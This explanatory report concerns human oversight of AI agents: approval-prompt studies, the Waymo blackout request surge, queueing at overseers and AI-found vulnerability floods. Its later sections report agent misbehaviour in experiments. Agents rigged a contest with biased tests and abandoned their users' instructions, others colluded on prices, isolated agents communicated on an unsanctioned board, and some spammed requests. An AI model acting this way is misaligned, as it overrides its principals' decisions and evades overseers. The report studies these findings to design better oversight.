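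Fewer prompts did not help people block more overreaching actions in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The study had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten, including all seven that overstepped. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

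So people did no better, even though they received 44% fewer prompts and most of those they did receive deserved a refusal. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. But the result is a reason not to assume that people will become careful once software has removed the routine requests, which is an assumption behind the best argument for automated reviewers.

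In a third group, people wrote rules for four kinds of action before the day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and later approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that they were asked about under these rules. Yan found that the share of overreaching actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that had to decide on every action.

### Which requests people still judge well

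People catch errors best when a request describes a consequence they understand and care about. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve every action refused a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time. They refused to let the assistant delete an old file, read bank transactions or buy travel insurance 65% of the time in each case. Only 12% refused a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well have welcomed. Some of these approvals may reflect what people wanted rather than a failure to notice.

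The firm's purchasing manager is likely to judge a plain description, such as "sign a one-year contract for $12,000 and store customer records abroad", better than the command that would submit the contract. The lawyer should see the original restriction on customer data next to that description. The evidence gives much less reason to trust people to review long runs of similar commands or to judge an agent's approach from a progress summary. For those tasks, the firm should rely more on fixed limits, automated reviewers and tests of the finished work.

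None of the experiments tested overseers who spend four minutes reading a contract. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when everything needed their approval. Slower reading might well catch more errors, but at 24 requests an hour it takes up 53% of overseers' time, which the firm would like to reduce.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The three main explanations are hard to tell apart because the experiments differ in all of them at once:

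| Experiment | Decisions per person | Harmful requests | What people saw | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 in long sessions | One | A command | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving everything | 18 | 39% | A plain description | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest display | 12 | 50% | A short description | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 12 | 50% | Instructions, exact action and consequence | 75.8% |

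Compared with Yan's participants, Anthropic's testers handled more requests, had fewer harmful ones to find, and saw prompts that were less helpful. They also worked on a different task, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

A better experiment would give everyone a two-hour session and vary three things independently:

- volume: 10 or 60 requests an hour
- rarity: 1% or 20% of the earlier requests are harmful
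- information: the prompt shows only a command, or also its effect and the user's instructions.

This makes eight groups. Random assignment would keep careless people from being concentrated in the busier sessions. Everyone would face the same harmful request at the end, so the researchers could compare catch rates even where harmful requests were rare. They should also include harmless requests that look suspicious, to see whether people had become better at recognizing harmful requests or were just refusing more. Having people work on safe copies of their own projects would make the consequences feel more real.

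About 210 participants would be enough to detect the effect of one factor if it changed the catch rate from 17% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting whether better information weakens the effect of volume by the same 12 percentage points would take about 850 participants, still fewer than Anthropic recruited.

The result would change what the firm should do first. If overseers miss errors mainly because they get too many requests, the firm should limit how many each overseer gets in a day. If they miss errors mainly because harmful requests are rare, fewer requests won't help unless a larger share of them are harmful, and planted errors may be worth the time they take. If the main cause is poor information in the prompts, the firm can keep its 12 agents and rewrite the prompts.

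## What happens when many agents ask at once?

An overseer who judges every request well can still fall behind if requests arrive together. The waiting times given earlier apply only if agents get stuck independently, so that busy minutes happen by chance and soon pass. But agents that share a supplier, a policy or a model can all get stuck for the same reason. Driverless taxis in San Francisco are an unusually well-documented example.

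### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they could also ask remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the traffic jams while they waited for an answer.

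Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid rides in driverless cars. Signals began failing around noon, but the cars had few problems for the next five hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary congestion.

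The surge also affected people who weren't involved in the cars' requests. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, so suspending the service didn't quickly clear the streets. The city warns that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

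Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, or about 43 cars per person. This ratio alone isn't enough to calculate their load. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that staff usually deal with a request within seconds, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. But Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies Markey questioned disclosed how often remote staff intervene.

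A rough calculation suggests that the timing of requests mattered more than their total number. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to a request that took 30 seconds to answer, 70 people could have answered them all in 50 minutes. The staff had less spare time than this implies, because the cars sent other kinds of requests and the staff also served other cities. The figure of 70 dates from two months later. Still, a team that can easily handle a day's requests can be overwhelmed if too many of them arrive within an hour.

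Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. The company said its confirmation rules dated from early deployment and that it was changing them to suit a larger fleet. Whether fewer confirmations make the cars less safe depends on how often staff told them not to go. Markey asked what share of sessions changed a car's driving plan, but Waymo gave no figure. If staff had objected to one crossing in 50, removing the check would have let 140 of the 7,000 go ahead wrongly.

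At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo described a new system for deciding which operational problems to handle first. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that the company declined to tell the city's supervisors the ratio of remote staff to operating vehicles. In May, the state regulator, CPUC, asked for Waymo's procedures during major disruptions, and in August it approved an expansion of the service. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that CPUC staff checked whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing requirements. The approval is therefore weak evidence that the fleet would cope with another blackout.

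### A surge at the 12-agent firm

Suppose the firm's document system fails and all 12 agents ask for help in the same minute. Answering all 12 requests takes 48 minutes of work, so three interchangeable overseers finish in 16 minutes. An agent waits six minutes on average before an overseer starts on its request, compared with 0.8 minutes when requests arrive at random.

One such surge in an eight-hour day leaves the average load at about 53% and raises the day's average wait only from 0.8 to 1.1 minutes. The firm should therefore also track its longest waits and test what happens when every agent asks at once.

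Agents' requests can also bunch together without an outage. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game together, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. Agents that make the same choices may also run into the same unclear instruction at about the same time. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds and models to vary more, but if a firm starts 12 copies of one purchasing agent at nine in the morning, they all have the same background and model.

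### What the remedies cost

Suppose all 12 agents need the same ruling. The main remedies would have these effects:

| Remedy | Overseers' time | Time until the last answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 min | 16 min | Agents stand idle |
| Three more overseers | 48 min | 8 min | Three more salaries |
| Safe default action | None at first | No answer needed at first | Work remains undone |
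| One merged question | 4 min | 4 min | One mistake reaches all 12 agents |
| Answer already on file | None | Immediate | The answer may be out of date |

Three more overseers would be busy for only 27% of an ordinary hour. The firm could borrow people from other work instead, but the same event may keep them busy too. On the day of the power cut, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than usual.

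If no one answers a request for help, an agent can fall back on a safe default, which works well when waiting does no harm. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if no remote assistant responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. But a default that is safe for one agent may be harmful when hundreds use it together. For example, several taxis waiting at the same junction can block the street. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent. For the firm, leaving one contract unsigned may be harmless, but leaving 12 renewals unsigned on the last day of the month could stop the business.

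Merging questions saves the most work without leaving the decision to a default. Neither the queue models nor the Pairwise Coordination Policy allows for it. Its main danger is that one wrong answer affects every contract it is used for. If the lawyer is wrong 5% of the time and a mistake costs $10,000 per contract, the expected loss across 12 contracts is $6,000 whether the agents ask once or 12 times. But a single shared answer carries a 5% chance of losing $120,000, while 12 independent answers carry a 46% chance of at least one mistake, usually only one or two.

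Asking separately gives less protection than this suggests, since a lawyer who misunderstands the rule will probably give the same wrong answer 12 times. Some of the 44 minutes saved would be better spent checking the answer. A second reviewer who independently catches 80% of the lawyer's mistakes would reduce the expected loss to $1,200 and take another four minutes.

The questions may also be less alike than they look. Eleven agents might be asking about ordinary customer records and one about medical records. If the firm's agents drafted a joint question through discussion, they might leave out the medical records. In one of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options when each agent held facts the others lacked. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent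 with all the facts was nearly always right. Software should attach every original request to the merged question and let the lawyer exclude some agents from the answer.

Reusing an answer later has the same risks, plus the risk that circumstances have changed. Waymo's blackout marker carries a similar risk. It is a single entry that gives context to every car in the region, so if nobody removed it when the power returned, all of them would have outdated information. The firm should record what each answer covers, when it expires and which agents relied on it, so that it can withdraw a bad answer everywhere.

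Batching means holding questions until an overseer can answer several together. Suppose the lawyer answers requests once an hour and spends two of the usual four minutes per question recalling background that related questions share. Four related questions would then take 10 minutes instead of 16. But each would also have waited about half an hour, so the firm would save six minutes of the lawyer's time and lose about two hours of agents' time. That is worthwhile only if the agents have other work or their tasks aren't urgent.

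Staggering agents' work can prevent a second surge. If one answer releases all 12 agents together and each works for exactly 30 minutes, their next questions will also arrive together. The firm could avoid that queue by restarting the agents in groups of three, four minutes apart. However, this delays them by six minutes on average, as long as they would have waited in the queue. Staggering is still worthwhile if overseers make worse decisions when facing a long queue, or if agents can do something else during the delay. In practice, differences in working time would spread the requests out somewhat anyway.

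### When different owners share the same people

A firm can limit how often its own agents ask for help, but not how often other firms' agents ask the same people. Suppose four firms share one outside lawyer, who takes an average of four minutes per answer, and each firm's agents send three requests an hour. The lawyer is busy 80% of the time, and the average wait is 16 minutes. If one firm's agents send four requests an hour instead of three, the average wait rises to 26 minutes.

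The extra request waits 26 minutes and adds ten minutes to each of the other 12, so it causes 146 minutes of waiting. The firm that sends it bears only 56 of those minutes, 26 for the new request and 30 for its three others. If the answer is worth 100 minutes of an agent's time, the firm gains by asking even though the four firms together lose. Each firm has the same incentive, so together they overuse the lawyer, much as herders may overgraze a shared pasture.

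Agents can make this much worse by repeating their requests. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that asked for access 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. The people sharing an overseer should therefore allow each agent only one open copy of a question, and give that question a place in the queue so that the agent gains nothing by asking again.

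San Francisco's emergency services are already a shared resource of this kind. Firefighters and other responders moved stalled Waymo cars in at least four incidents during the power cut, and the city expects more companies to put driverless cars on its streets. The city has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet size.

### Open-source maintainers and AI-found bugs

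Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, look after software that anyone may use and have limited time to handle reports from many senders. In 2026, AI reduced the work of finding bugs much more than the work of fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's effort to secure important software, reports that its model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model found what it estimated were 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The bottleneck was now people's capacity to check the vulnerabilities, report them and write patches to fix them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

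Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 of them, of which maintainers had patched 75. That number is low partly because the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches, but Anthropic also calls the security ecosystem "already-overloaded". By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 findings, including less serious bugs, and maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

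Most of these reports were probably about real bugs. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of the findings the model had rated serious. They found that 90.6% were valid but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated, so a maintainer who sorted reports by the model's rating would treat many as more urgent than they were.

Maintainers and senders could respond in several ways:

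- A quota limits how many reports each sender may submit. Anthropic has in effect set itself one, since Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* commits the company to pacing its reports to what maintainers can handle. A quota encourages senders to choose their most important reports, but the rest of the bugs stay unfixed for longer. If four senders may each submit ten reports a week, a fifth sender still raises the total from 40 to 50.
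- A deposit, returned if the report is valid, discourages careless senders. With a $50 deposit, a sender that is right 90.6% of the time loses $4.70 per report on average, while one that is right 10% of the time loses $45. Deposits would do little to slow a flood of valid reports, and could put off volunteers who can't afford them.
- Closing a bounty scheme, which pays people for finding bugs, removes the reward for speculative reports. But it also removes the reward for careful ones, and has no effect on senders that weren't seeking payment.

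None of these gives the maintainer more time. Senders can reduce the work per report by checking their findings, removing duplicates and suggesting a fix. Anthropic does some of this, but not always successfully. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that it lowered several totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings. Separate senders would have more trouble spotting duplicates, because they usually keep vulnerabilities secret until maintainers have had time to fix them.

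### When agents settle matters among themselves

Agents could reduce surges in requests by talking to one another before they ask a person. One agent may already have the answer, or several may agree on which of them should ask. But they might also settle matters that a person should decide.

Anthropic tested how agents handle incompatible instructions by putting three copies of a model on the same software project. It told each copy to rewrite the program in a different language and didn't mention the other copies. In most runs with two older models, one agent locked the others out or the conflict never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

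In many of the truces, agents removed the programs they had used against each other, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent promoting Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although nobody had authorised them to choose the language this way. Such an outcome would still count as a truce, so the truce rate doesn't show how often agents left the decision to people.

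The same could happen at the firm. If the manager's agent is told to buy the cheapest analytics service and the lawyer's agent is told to keep records in the country, the two might agree to use the cheapest service for a trial period. The agents would send no request, so the overseers would have less work, but the lawyer would not get to make a decision that was theirs to make.

Forbidding agents to send one another messages may not prevent this. In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026),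 published by the evaluator METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

Banning coordination altogether would also cause problems, since the agents would duplicate work and ask the same questions. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it is difficult to get agents to cooperate while avoiding collusion and conflict. A firm could let agents exchange facts in a log that people can read, but require them to report any conflict between their instructions to whoever gave those instructions.

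### One channel to the overseers, or several

A single recorded channel for requests makes duplicates and sudden increases easier to detect, and lets an auditor see which question led to which answer. The team of 1,000 agents that Martin describes used a similar channel for its work, with a gateway to the shared code and database as each agent's only connection out of its sandbox. But a fault in a single channel can cut every agent off from the overseers. A lead agent or program that merges requests can also leave out an objection without the overseers knowing.

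Independent channels protect against both problems only if different people answer them, and they help little if the same event overwhelms them all. Waymo's hotline for first responders was separate from the system that handled the cars' requests, but the company told San Francisco's supervisors that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline.

The firm could send ordinary requests through one channel and keep a second for emergencies and for agents to report that a merged question misrepresents their case. Keeping one of the three overseers free to answer the second channel would raise the load on the other two from 53% to 80%, and the average wait in their shared queue from 0.8 minutes to about seven. It would be better to have someone outside the queue answer it, such as the IT manager, with the authority to stop any agent.
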